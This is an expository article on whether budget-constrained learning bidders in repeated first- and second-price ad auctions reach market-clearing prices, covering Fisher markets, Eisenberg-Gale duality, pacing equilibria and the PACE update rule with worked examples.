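# Whether independent learning bidders in repeated auctions reach market-clearing prices

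## Repeated auctions, budgets and what each bidder sees

A repeated auction market sells items one after another to the same group of bidders. The main real example is online advertising. When someone opens a web page, an automated auction determines which ad appears there, usually within half a second. Each advertiser enters a long series of these auctions with a limited budget.

The economic benchmark for such a market is a market-clearing equilibrium, in which each bidder gets the best bundle it can afford at the going prices and every item with a positive price sells in full. A central planner who knew everyone's values and budgets could compute those prices. Real bidders know much less, and each adjusts its bids based on its own results in earlier auctions, without coordination. The question is whether they still reach the market-clearing prices.

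Whether independent learning bidders approach market-clearing prices depends on the payment rule and on how the bidders adjust. In first-price auctions they do, under certain conditions. Gao, Kroer and Peysakhovich (2021), in *Online Market Equilibrium with Application to Fair Division*, proved that bidders who all follow one simple rule approach the market-clearing equilibrium if the items are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026) extends the approach to bidders who also require a minimum return on their spending, and each bidder updates using only its own value and whether it won. In second-price auctions, the results vary by market. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, survey markets where bids converge to a unique equilibrium, a two-bidder market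 where the end point depends on the start, and a three-bidder market where bids can circle forever.

### Payment rules, budgets and multipliers

The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. Suppose an ad slot is worth $4 to an advertiser who bids $2, and the best rival bid is $1.50. The advertiser wins and pays $2 in a first-price auction or $1.50 in a second-price auction.

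In a second-price auction, a bidder with no budget limit does best by bidding its full value, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids its full value gains nothing from winning. It has to bid less to profit, and how much less is best depends on its rivals' bids, which it cannot see.

Online ads are sold through both first-price and second-price auctions. According to *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (Wang and Jiang, 2026), the display advertising exchanges AppNexus, Index Exchange and OpenX began switching to first-price auctions in 2017 and finished by 2018, and Google Ad Manager had switched by the end of 2019. Wang and Jiang report that search ads are still sold through second-price auctions. AppNexus reported in 2018 that many large buyers had not yet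 changed how they bid, and spending rose sharply for those who kept bidding their full value.

A bidder's per-auction budget is its total budget divided by the number of auctions, so $1,000 over 10,000 auctions gives ten cents per auction. Some models make the total a hard cap, so a bidder who runs out must stop. Gao and colleagues instead treat the per-auction budget as a target rate of spending, and warn that under a hard cap their method may leave some bidders without money near the end. Models also differ in whether bidders maximize the value they win minus what they pay, or just the value they win, with money only as a limit. Many advertisers who care about clicks or sales are in the second group.

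A bidder with a budget can set its bids by multiplying every item's value by the same number. Suppose a dollar kept for later would bring in α dollars of extra gain. Buying an item at price p then means giving up p dollars and the αp they would have gained, so the purchase is worth making only if the item's value v is at least (1 + α)p. In a second-price auction, a bid of v/(1 + α) wins exactly the items that pass this test. The factor 1/(1 + α) is called the bidding multiplier, or pacing multiplier. The advertiser above, with a value of $4 and a bid of $2, has a multiplier of 0.5.

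The bidder does not know α in advance, so it has to find its multiplier by trial and error. In *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026), the learning bidder raises its multiplier after paying less than its per-auction budget and lowers it after paying more, in proportion to the gap. If the rival's bids come from a fixed distribution that ignores the learner, this search finds the best multiplier, and in a second-price auction no other way of bidding does better.

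The derivation fails in first-price auctions, where the bid also sets the price. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that the best bid there is a non-linear function of value, so a bidder who multiplies all its values by one number generally does worse than it could. Convergence proofs for first-price auctions in which everyone bids this way therefore assume behavior that can be justified by the bidder's own interest in second-price auctions.

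### What a bidder sees, and what ignorance costs it

With own-auction feedback, a bidder sees its value for the item, whether it won, and what it paid. How much this reveals about rivals depends on the auction format. The winner of a second-price auction learns the highest rival bid, because that is the price it pays. The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid and learns only that no one bid more. Losers in both formats learn only that someone bid at least as much as they did.

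What bidders can see varies between auctions. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi, 2023), which came from work at Amazon Ads, describes advertisers who see neither their rivals' bids nor their identities and who learn the price only when they win. Buyers on Google's exchange get more information. When Google announced its switch to first-price auctions, it promised buyers the minimum bid that would have won. According to *Bid data sharing*, Google's help page for buyers, every valid bidder now receives that figure, whether it won or lost. The figure is in effect the highest rival bid, or the seller's floor if that is higher. Buyers still do not see the full list of bids, which goes to the publishers who sell the space.

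Regret puts a number on what a bidder loses by knowing less. It is the gap between what the learner obtained and what the best fixed choice in hindsight would have obtained. If u_t(b) is the gain that a bid b would have brought in auction t, and b_t is the bid actually made, then over T auctions

regret = max over b of Σ u_t(b) − Σ u_t(b_t).

"Low regret" means this total grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per auction approaches zero. When bidders have budgets, the fixed choice in the comparison is usually a multiplier that would have kept the bidder within budget.

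*The Role of Transparency in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Unknown Valuations* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) derives the lowest regret that a single bidder without a budget can guarantee under four levels of disclosure. The bidder bids before knowing what the item is worth. The rates below hold, up to logarithmic factors, when values and rival bids are independent draws from one unknown distribution.

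| Feedback | Highest rival bid | Own value | Regret over T auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | always | always | √T |
| Transparent | always | after a win | √T |
| Semi-transparent | after a loss | after a win | T^(2/3) |
| Bandit | never | after a win | proportional to T |

Over a million auctions, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, so a seller who publishes only the winning bid slows learning about tenfold, ignoring constants. Under bandit feedback (the last row), learning can fail altogether, because the best bid can lie in a tiny interval that a bidder will never find from wins and losses alone. If the distribution is not too concentrated at any point, the rate improves to T^(2/3).

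Own-auction feedback in a first-price auction is close to that last row, except that the bidder knows its value before it bids. The positive results for first-price markets hold even with so little feedback, partly because their bidders have an easier task. They only need to fit a multiplier to their budget, which they can do from their own running totals, whereas finding the most profitable bid requires knowing how high rivals bid.

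### The work that stays with the center

"Decentralized" describes the information each bidder's rule uses. A central platform still collects the bids in every auction, picks the winner, charges it and announces the result. *Nonstationary Dual Averaging and Online Fair Allocation* (2022), which studies the same bidding rule as Gao and colleagues, describes the auction as the only centralized step in each round. Either the bidders or the platform can update the multipliers.

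The center also breaks ties, and how it does so can matter. Gao and colleagues allow any tie-breaking rule but, for concreteness, give the item to the tied bidder with the lowest number. Aggarwal and colleagues define a second-price equilibrium for bidders with budgets as a multiplier for each bidder and a division of every tied item that keeps everyone within budget. No bidder could calculate that division from its own results, so someone has to supply it or the auctions have to produce it over time.

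On advertising platforms, the center often does much more. An advertiser typically states a goal and a limit, such as a daily budget, and software from the platform or an outside firm turns these into a bid for each auction. Google's help page *Smart Bidding* describes strategies in which Google's AI sets the bid in every auction, and Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids* put the share of its advertisers using automated bidding at more than 80% in spring 2021. The same software predicts how likely a click or a sale is, so the platform often estimates the values that the theory treats as private. The platform may also keep part of the payment rule secret. Chen and colleagues note that ad services sometimes disclose that a reserve price exists but not what it is or how they compute it.

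This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which restrict what each bidder's update takes as input but not who owns the computer that runs it. So a theorem about bidders who share no information can apply to a market in which one company runs most of the bidding.

### Two kinds of convergence

Learning bidders can "reach" an equilibrium in two senses. Their bids can approach it, which is called last-iterate convergence. Time-average convergence requires only that the averages of their bids over time approach it, so the bids themselves may keep moving.

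*Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (Fikioris, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule under which bids can keep changing while their average stays fixed. After each auction, the bidder changes its bid by η(ρ − p), where ρ is its per-auction budget, p is what it just paid and η is a small step size. Suppose two bidders in a first-price market value every win equally and have equal budgets, with money scaled so that ρ = 0.5 for each, and let η = 0.1. If one bids 1 and the other 0.95, the first wins and pays 1, which is 0.5 more than its per-auction budget, so it lowers its bid by 0.05. The second pays nothing and raises its bid by 0.05. The two bids have now swapped, and they swap again after every auction, so each bidder alternates between 1 and 0.95 indefinitely, with an average bid of 0.975.

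This cycle is harmless because each bidder wins every second auction and spends exactly its budget, which gives the same result as splitting tied items equally at the market-clearing price of 1. The swing is half of η, so a smaller step narrows it.

But steady average bids don't determine the price. If the two bidders instead alternated between 2 and 0, in opposite order, each would bid 1 on average, but the seller would collect 2 in every auction. The highest bid sets the price, and the average of the highest bids can exceed the highest average bid. We can therefore conclude little about prices from a theorem about average bids without also showing that spending and winnings average out correctly.

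Cycling around a fixed average is also common in games other than auctions. In Matching Pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) shows that players using standard learning rules circle this equilibrium while their time averages converge to it. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) describes an earlier finding by Bailey and Piliouras about two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When both players use multiplicative weights, a popular low-regret method, their strategies drift away from an equilibrium in which each player uses every action with positive probability, although their time averages still converge.

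For bidders with budgets, the kind of convergence can depend on how payments respond to bids. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) studies bidders who update their multipliers using only their realized spending. If payments respond strongly enough when all bids rise together, these updates converge to an approximate equilibrium. Under a weaker condition on payments, a multiplicative-weights version has the equilibrium properties only in its time average.

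### Why general theory does not settle the question

Many learning methods guarantee low regret. By a classical theorem, if every player in a repeated game has low regret, the overall record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over all players' joint choices such that no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed choice while the others keep to the distribution. The players' choices can be correlated, as they will be when all the players react to the same history.

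The set of coarse equilibria is too large to pin down a price. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, proved that in a first-price auction without budgets, a coarse equilibrium can bring the seller as little as 26% of the second-highest value, even if nobody bids above value. This happens in a case with two bidders who both value the item at 1. A random draw gives both the same bid x, and a coin flip decides the winner. The chance that x is at most b is 1/(e(1 − b)), for b between 0 and 1 − 1/e, where e is about 2.718. The average price is then 1 − 2/e, or about 0.26, and each bidder gains 1/e on average. A bidder who ignores the draw and always bids just above b wins with probability 1/(e(1 − b)) and gains slightly less than 1 − b from each win. That averages at most 1/e, so neither bidder has a reason to ignore the draw. The market-clearing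 price, however, is 1, because at any lower price both bidders want the item.

Particular learning methods may avoid such outcomes, but low regret alone does not rule them out. When bidders have budgets, even the classical theorem no longer applies, because it treats each round as a separate game, while money spent in one auction is unavailable in later ones. Fikioris and colleagues note that the known low-regret methods for bidders with budgets give strong guarantees only in stationary environments. For example, Wang and Jiang's bidder achieves regret of order √T when its values are drawn independently from one distribution, but the proof also assumes that the highest rival bid in each auction is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. This assumption is reasonable for a large crowd whose behavior is stable on average, but it fits poorly when a few rivals are also learning, since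 their bids shift in response to the bidder's own.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) identifies a more basic obstacle. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment does not depend on the other players' payoffs, though it may depend on the player's own payoffs and on everything the others are currently doing. The paper proves that no smooth uncoupled rule in continuous time converges to the Nash equilibrium in every game that has exactly one. The theorem also requires that equilibrium to be stable in the usual sense.

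One of their two proofs uses a game in which three players each choose between two actions, and each wants to differ from the next player around a circle. In the only equilibrium, everyone plays each action half the time. A slight change to player 3's payoffs changes only player 1's equilibrium probability, because player 1 must keep player 3 indifferent. A convergent rule has to be at rest at the new equilibrium. But player 1's adjustment ignores player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also be at rest at that same point in the original game. Near the original equilibrium, then, a small change in player 1's own probability produces no correcting movement by player 1. The same holds for the other two players. Stability would require the three players' responses to changes in their own probabilities to sum to a negative number, but they sum to zero.

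Bidders who get feedback only from their own auctions know less than these players, who can at least observe one another's strategies. Seeing more of rivals' bids would therefore not remove the obstacle. Hart and Mas-Colell mention a parallel result for markets, which they credit to Saari and Simon (1978): if each good's price adjusts without regard to conditions in the markets for other goods, no adjustment process guarantees convergence to market-clearing prices in general.

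The theorem covers only smooth rules, and many bidders fall outside that class because auction outcomes often jump when a bidder goes from losing to winning, and because bidders adjust in discrete steps. Its proof also does not cover uncoupled rules that move at random, which *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) later studied. The 2003 result is only that no rule works in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell list families of games where uncoupled rules do converge, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's incentives. A player who knows that a game belongs to such a family can infer something about the others' payoffs without anyone revealing them.

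So a positive result for auctions has to come from something specific to auctions. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (2026) cites proofs that the single-item first-price auction violates two standard conditions used to prove convergence. One is monotonicity, which roughly prevents the paths from two different starting points from moving apart. The other is the weaker Minty condition, which requires that players' adjustments never point away from some fixed solution.

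Learning works for bidders with budgets in first-price auctions because their separate updates together solve an optimization problem, which no bidder needs to know about. When everyone uses the payment-based rule of Fikioris and colleagues, the bids move together as if descending a single convex (bowl-shaped) function whose lowest point has every bid equal to 1. The multipliers of Gao and colleagues likewise follow a standard optimization method applied to a convex problem whose solution gives the market-clearing prices.

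## Market-clearing prices when bidders have budgets

The convex problem behind the first-price results describes a market that economists studied long before online advertising. *PDHCG* (2025), a paper on computing equilibria in very large markets, traces the subject to Léon Walras, who asked in 1874 whether some set of prices would let every consumer buy its best bundle while all markets cleared at once. Irving Fisher later worked on computing such prices in a related model with separate buyers and sellers. In a Fisher market, each buyer has a fixed budget and the supply of each good is fixed.

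### Fisher markets

A Fisher market has n bidders and m items. Bidder i has a budget B_i and values all of item j at v_ij. Values are additive, so if bidder i receives a fraction x_ij of each item j, its total value is Σ_j v_ij x_ij. Fractions make sense in advertising because one "item" can stand for thousands of similar ad slots. In a repeated market, x_ij is the share of auctions for type-j items that bidder i wins.

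In the basic Fisher market, bidders have no other use for money, so each spends its whole budget. Bidder i buys only the items that give it the most value per dollar, v_ij/p_j, where v_ij is its value for item j and p_j is the item's price. In a market-clearing equilibrium, these purchases use up the full supply of every item with a positive price.

Suppose one unit of each of two items is for sale, and bidders A and B each have a budget of 0.5. (In a repeated market, this is what each bidder can spend in a round in which each item comes up once.) A values item 1 at 3 and item 2 at 1, while B values item 1 at 1 and item 2 at 2. The market-clearing price of each item is 0.5. At those prices, A gets 6 units of value per dollar from item 1 and 2 from item 2, so it spends its whole budget on item 1 and buys exactly one unit. B gets 2 per dollar from item 1 and 4 from item 2, so it buys exactly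 one unit of item 2. Both items sell in full and both budgets run out.

Other prices fail this test. At prices of 0.6 for item 1 and 0.4 for item 2, each bidder still prefers the same item as before. But A can afford only 0.83 units of item 1, and B wants 1.25 units of item 2 when only one exists.

When all budgets are equal, as they are here, no bidder prefers another's bundle to its own, because it could have bought that bundle instead. This property, called envy-freeness, is one reason researchers who study fair division use the same model.

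### The Eisenberg-Gale program

A planner who knows all the values and budgets can find the equilibrium by solving one optimization problem, which Eisenberg and Gale published in 1959:

maximize Σ_i B_i log u_i

subject to u_i ≤ Σ_j v_ij x_ij for every bidder, Σ_i x_ij ≤ 1 for every item, and x_ij ≥ 0.

Here u_i is the total value that bidder i wins. Because of the logarithm, the solution doesn't depend on the units in which a bidder measures value, since doubling all of one bidder's values only adds a constant to the objective. Each bidder's term is weighted by its budget, so with equal budgets the solution maximizes the product of the u_i.

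Prices do not appear in this program. They come from its dual, a second optimization problem with one variable for each constraint of the first. Cole, Devanur and colleagues (2016), in *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare*, give the dual as

minimize Σ_j p_j − Σ_i B_i log β_i

subject to p_j ≥ β_i v_ij for every bidder i and item j.

To derive it, attach a weight β_i to the constraint on bidder i's value and a weight p_j to the supply of item j, and add the weighted constraints to the original objective. After rearranging, the total is

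Σ_j p_j + Σ_i (B_i log u_i − β_i u_i) + Σ_i Σ_j (β_i v_ij − p_j) x_ij.

With the weights fixed, we choose u and x to maximize this total. If β_i v_ij were greater than p_j for some bidder and item, raising x_ij would increase the total without limit, which is why the dual requires p_j ≥ β_i v_ij. If β_i v_ij is less than p_j, the best choice is x_ij = 0. So bidder i receives part of item j only if β_i v_ij equals the item's price p_j.

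The term B_i log u_i − β_i u_i is largest where B_i/u_i = β_i. Each β_i is therefore the bidder's budget divided by the value it wins. Substituting u_i = B_i/β_i back in gives the dual objective, apart from a constant. And because the dual minimizes the sum of prices, each price falls until it meets the largest β_i v_ij among the bidders:

p_j = max over i of β_i v_ij.

This amounts to a separate first-price auction for each item, with β_i as bidder i's multiplier and tied bidders sharing the item. In the example, A's multiplier is 0.5/3 = 1/6 and B's is 0.5/2 = 1/4.

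| Bidder | Multiplier | Bid on item 1 | Bid on item 2 | Wins | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.167 | Item 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Item 2 | 0.5 |

The auctions also satisfy the definition of market clearing. Bidder i pays β_i times the value it wins, which equals its budget B_i because β_i = B_i/u_i. The items it wins give it 1/β_i of value per dollar, which is 6 for A and 4 for B. No item would give it more, because p_j is at least β_i v_ij, so it cannot spend its money better at these prices.

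Ties matter when budgets and tastes match less neatly. Suppose B's budget rises to 2 while A's stays at 0.5. B can no longer spend its whole budget on item 2 at a good rate, so it also competes for item 1. The new prices are 5/6 for item 1 and 5/3 for item 2, with multipliers of 5/18 for A and 5/6 for B. Both bid 5/6 on item 1, and the multipliers alone do not determine how it is split. Market clearing requires A to get 60% and B 40%, because any other split would put one of them over budget and leave the other with money to spare.

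The dual also shows why there is only one set of market-clearing prices. Each term −B_i log β_i is strictly convex in β_i, so only one set of multipliers can minimize the total, and those multipliers determine the prices and the value each bidder wins. *Bootstrapping Fisher Market Equilibrium and First-Price Pacing Equilibrium* (2024) states this uniqueness result for a more general market, with a distribution over item types instead of a fixed list of items. That version suits repeated auctions, where each auction draws a new item. The paper treats the items observed so far as a finite sample from the underlying market.

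The allocation can still vary. If two bidders with equal budgets value two items identically, each could take one item or half of both, at the same prices and with the same total value.

### Bidders who value unspent money

In the basic model, bidders with large budgets can pay more for an item than it is worth to them. If A and B each had a budget of 4, both market-clearing prices would be 4, and A would pay 4 for an item worth 3 to it. This is rational only because money has no other use in the model, whereas an actual advertiser could keep it.

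Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2019), in *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets*, study bidders who value an unspent dollar at one dollar. They define a first-price pacing equilibrium as a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each bidder, together with a division of the items, that meets four conditions:

- Every item goes to its highest bidder at that bidder's own bid, and tied bidders may share it.
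- Every item that attracts a positive bid sells in full.
- No bidder pays more than its budget.
- A bidder with money left over has a multiplier of 1.

Under the last condition, bidders scale down their bids only if they would otherwise overspend. With budgets of 4, both multipliers equal 1 and the prices are 3 and 2, so A keeps 1 and B keeps 2. With budgets of 0.5, both multipliers are below 1, so the table above already shows a first-price pacing equilibrium.

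The optimization problem needs only a small change. Let δ_i be the money that bidder i keeps. The program becomes

maximize Σ_i (B_i log u_i − δ_i), with u_i ≤ Σ_j v_ij x_ij + δ_i and δ_i ≥ 0,

and the limits on supply stay the same. In the dual, the only new constraint is β_i ≤ 1. Keeping money works like buying an extra item that is always available and returns one dollar of value per dollar. A bidder who does so must have a multiplier of exactly 1, since otherwise some item in the auctions would give it a better return. Conitzer and colleagues prove that the solutions of this program are exactly the first-price pacing equilibria. Standard software solved each of their test markets, which had up to 8 bidders and 14 items, in under two milliseconds.

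Borgs and coauthors proved in 2007 that such an equilibrium exists. Conitzer and colleagues prove existence again in a way that also gives uniqueness. They start from all the sets of multipliers that keep every bidder within budget, including those that hold bidders back unnecessarily. If each bidder is given the higher of its multipliers from any two such sets, the combined set also keeps everyone within budget. Each bidder has the same multiplier as in one of the original sets and faces rival bids at least as high as it did there. It therefore wins no more than it did in that original set, pays the same price for what it still wins, and spends no more.

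In the example, both bidders stay within budget with multipliers of 1/6 for A and 1/10 for B, and also with 1/10 for A and 1/4 for B. Taking the larger multiplier for each bidder gives the equilibrium, 1/6 for A and 1/4 for B.

It follows that one set of multipliers is at least as high for every bidder as any other affordable set. This highest set is an equilibrium, because if a bidder had money left while bidding below value, its multiplier and those of any bidders tied with it could rise slightly without putting anyone over budget. No lower set is an equilibrium. The bidders whose multipliers are lower than in the highest set would together win no more than they do there and pay lower prices, so at least one of them would have money left while bidding below value.

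The argument depends on the first-price rule. If winners paid the second-highest bid, rivals who raised their bids could increase what a bidder pays for the items it still wins, so the bidder could exceed its budget without changing its own multiplier.

This equilibrium is also a fairly steady target for learning bidders when budgets change. Conitzer and colleagues prove that raising one bidder's budget never lowers total revenue and never raises it by more than the increase in the budget. If a budget grows by 10%, no bidder's multiplier falls and none rises by more than 10%. Changes in values have less predictable effects. In one of their examples, the first bidder values two items at 10 and 5, the second values them at 0 and 5, and their budgets are 10 and 5. Both bid their full values, and revenue is 15. If the first bidder's value for the second item rises to 10, its multiplier falls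 to 1/2. It then spends its whole budget buying both items at 5 each, and revenue drops to 10.

### How pacing equilibrium relates to market clearing

For bidders who value unspent money, a first-price pacing equilibrium is the same as a market-clearing equilibrium if bidders ignore supply limits when they decide how much they want. This condition matters because, under Conitzer and colleagues' formal definition of competitive equilibrium, a bidder cannot demand more than the one unit that exists.

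Suppose one bidder has a budget of 1 and values the only item for sale at 2. At a price of 0.5, a bidder who knows that only one unit exists buys it and keeps the remaining 0.5. The item sells in full and the bidder can do no better, so 0.5 is a competitive equilibrium price under that definition, and so is any other price up to 1. A bidder who ignores the supply limit would want two units at 0.5, because each dollar spent returns four dollars of value. For that bidder, supply equals demand only at a price of 1, which is also the first-price outcome, with a bidder multiplier of 1/2.

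Conitzer and colleagues exclude the lower prices by requiring each bidder to have a single rate of return across all the items it buys, which must be 1 if the bidder has money left. They call the result an equal-rates competitive equilibrium and prove that it coincides with first-price pacing equilibrium. The corresponding concept for second-price auctions, second-price pacing equilibrium, clears the market only for bidders who take the supply limit into account.

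The match with market clearing depends on selling one item per auction. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* shows that it can fail in first-price position auctions, where each auction sells several ranked slots, as on a search results page. Under mild convexity assumptions, these auctions still have exactly one set of equilibrium multipliers, which a similar convex program can find. Bidders could therefore have a single point to converge to, but it may not clear the market.

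In the single-item case, every bidder's total payment is the smaller of its budget and the value it wins, because a bidder with a multiplier of 1 pays the full value of what it wins and everyone else pays their whole budget. The seller's revenue therefore equals liquid welfare, the total value won with each bidder's contribution capped at its budget. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* proves that equilibrium liquid welfare is at least half the maximum for a class of mechanisms that includes these auctions.

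### Why market clearing is not Nash equilibrium

Market clearing requires that no bidder could get a better bundle at the going prices, while Nash equilibrium requires that no bidder could gain by changing their own bids. These conditions differ in first-price auctions because a winner's bid is the price.

In the example, A pays 0.5 for item 1 although B bids only 0.25 for it. The price is 0.5 only because A bids 0.5, so A could get the item for less if it did not treat the price as given. It could bid 0.26, still win item 1, and save 0.24 per round. With the savings, it could win item 2 at 0.51 in about 47% of rounds, which would raise its value per round from 3 to about 3.47 with the same budget.

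No single multiplier can produce those bids, because A would be bidding about twice as much for item 2 as for item 1 while valuing it only a third as much. If A must use one multiplier and cares only about the value it wins, it cannot improve on 1/6 while B's bids stay the same. Raising the multiplier makes A pay more for item 1, and lowering it wins nothing extra. If A also values unspent money, it can gain by lowering its multiplier to just above 1/12, which still wins item 1 at about half the price.

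The gap is clearest for bidders who do not exhaust their budgets, since in a first-price pacing equilibrium they bid their full value and make no profit. In second-price auctions, by contrast, pacing equilibria coincide with Nash equilibria under standard models of how budgets work, according to *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms*.

The first-price concept therefore needs another justification. *Pacing Equilibrium in First Price Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the 2019 paper, justifies it on the grounds that software often sets the bids. It cites Facebook's ad-creation process, in which advertisers enter the action they want people to take, the audience, the placement and the budget, but not the value of reaching one person. The platform can build its software to use one multiplier. The paper's simulations suggest that advertisers gain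 little by misreporting their inputs.

This defense fits display advertising less well than some other markets. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the recent switch to first-price auctions happened in display advertising, where buyers typically bid in real time instead of leaving their budgets to a central pacing system. The intermediaries who bid for them probably run their own pacing systems, but those systems need not use a single multiplier.

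Even an advertiser who controls only its budget can affect prices. In *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023) give an example with two advertisers who compete for one type of ad slot and set budgets but no maximum bid. They split the slots in proportion to their budgets, and the price of the whole supply is the sum of the two budgets. If one advertiser's budget is 1, the other gets 90% of the slots with a budget of 9, at a price of 10. Another 9% of the slots would cost 0.9 at that price, but to get them the advertiser must raise its budget from 9 to 99, which raises the price to 100. Feng and colleagues prove that prices react this sharply only when one advertiser already wins a very large share of some type of slot. Treating prices as given is therefore a reasonable approximation for a small bidder but not for a dominant one.

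### Price adjustment without an auctioneer

Economists have a much older account of how a market might find its clearing prices. Avigdor-Elgrabli, Rabani and Yadgar (2014), in *Convergence of Tâtonnement in Fisher Markets*, credit it to Walras, who proposed in 1874 that prices rise when demand exceeds supply and fall when supply exceeds demand. This process is called tâtonnement, French for "groping". The usual version has a central agent who announces prices, adds up what everyone wants to buy at those prices, and adjusts them. In its simplest form, each price changes by

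p_j(t+1) = p_j(t) + η z_j(t),

where z_j is the excess demand for item j and η is a small step size. In the example, start from prices of 0.6 and 0.4 with η = 0.1. Excess demand is −0.17 for item 1 and 0.25 for item 2, so the next prices are about 0.583 and 0.425, both closer to 0.5.

This process also solves the Eisenberg-Gale dual. For given prices, the best choice of β_i is the largest one the constraints allow, which is the lowest p_j/v_ij among the items. Substituting that into the dual leaves a function of prices alone:

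Σ_j p_j − Σ_i B_i log(min over j of p_j/v_ij).

Cole and colleagues point out that the slope of this function with respect to each price equals that item's excess supply. Raising the prices of over-demanded items therefore lowers the function and moves prices toward market-clearing levels.

With additive values, though, a bidder can switch its whole budget from one item to another after a tiny price change, which can stop prices from settling. *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets* (Nan, Gao and Kroer, 2024) gives an example with one buyer who has a budget of 1 and values two items equally. The market-clearing prices are 0.5 and 0.5. If prices start at 0.5 and 0.6, with η = 0.1, the buyer spends everything on the cheaper item and demands two units of it, so that item's price rises to 0.6 while the other falls to 0.5. The two prices swap again at every later step.

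A smaller step size shrinks this cycle. Nan and colleagues prove that if the step size is small enough and starting prices are not too low, the squared distance to the market-clearing prices falls by a constant factor with each update, up to an error that vanishes as the step size goes to zero. The result applies to the prices themselves, not just their averages, and also holds for bidders who value unspent money. In their experiments on random markets and on a market built from movie ratings, larger step sizes brought prices close to market-clearing levels sooner but left a larger final error. Step sizes that adapt over time can remove this error.

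In tâtonnement, every bidder must see the price of every item and work out its best bundle, and the central agent must learn the total demand for each item before it can change any price. A sequence of first-price auctions requires neither, because no one announces prices in advance. The price of each item is the highest bid.

Before reaching equilibrium, the two processes also violate different equilibrium conditions. In tâtonnement, bidders always plan to spend exactly their budgets, but their demands do not match supply until prices are right. In the auctions, each item goes to its highest bidder, so sales match supply from the start, but bidders may spend too much or too little until the multipliers are right. If A used a multiplier of 1/4 instead of 1/6, it would still win one unit of item 1 per round, but it would pay 0.75 and exceed its budget.

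For the auctions, the useful form of the dual keeps the multipliers and eliminates the prices. Replacing each price with the highest bid gives

Σ_j (max over i of β_i v_ij) − Σ_i B_i log β_i.

Except at ties, the slope of this function with respect to bidder i's multiplier is the value the bidder wins minus B_i/β_i. When A's multiplier is 1/4, the slope is 3 − 0.5/(1/4) = 1, which is positive, so A should lower its multiplier. At 1/10, the slope is 3 − 5 = −2, so A should raise it. A can calculate these slopes from its own budget, multiplier and the value it has won, without knowing any rival's bid. The learning rule of Gao and colleagues uses this fact.

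## First-price auctions: bidding from the value won so far

Gao and colleagues call their rule PACE, short for "Pace According to Current Estimated utility". Each bidder starts with some multiplier, and every auction then runs through the same steps:

1. An item arrives, and each bidder sees its own value for it.
2. Each bidder bids that value times its current multiplier.
3. The highest bidder gets the whole item and pays its own bid.
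4. Each bidder recomputes the average value it has won per auction so far, counting every loss as zero.
5. Each bidder divides its per-auction budget by that average to get its next multiplier. If the result falls outside a fixed interval, the bidder uses the nearest end of the interval instead.

In symbols, if B_i is bidder i's per-auction budget and ū_i(t) is the average value it has won over the first t auctions, its next multiplier is

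β_i(t+1) = B_i / ū_i(t), clipped to an interval [l_i, h_i].

The division comes from the Eisenberg-Gale program, where a bidder's equilibrium multiplier equals its budget divided by the value it wins. The bidder doesn't know what it would win in equilibrium, so it uses what it has won so far. A loss lowers the bidder's average value won, which raises its next multiplier. A win usually lowers the multiplier, but winning an item worth less than the average raises it.

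Feedback from the bidder's own auctions is more than enough for this rule, because the update uses only the bidder's value and whether it won, not the price. The bidder also doesn't need to know how many auctions remain, and unlike tâtonnement, the rule has no step size to choose.

### Five auctions in the two-bidder market

Suppose bidders A and B from the earlier example meet in a long series of auctions, each for item 1 or item 2 with equal probability. A values the items at 3 and 1, B values them at 1 and 2, and each has a per-auction budget of 0.25. As before, in the equilibrium A wins every item 1 with a multiplier of 1/6, and B wins every item 2 with a multiplier of 1/4.

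Both bidders start with a multiplier of 1, so they bid their full values, and all multipliers are clipped to between 0.05 and 1. If the first five items are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, the auctions go as follows.

| Auction | Item | A's multiplier | B's multiplier | A's bid | B's bid | Result | A's average value won | B's average value won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | A pays 3 | 3 | 0 |
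| 2 | 1 | 0.083 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | B pays 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 1 | B pays 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | B pays 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | A pays 1 | 1.2 | 1 |

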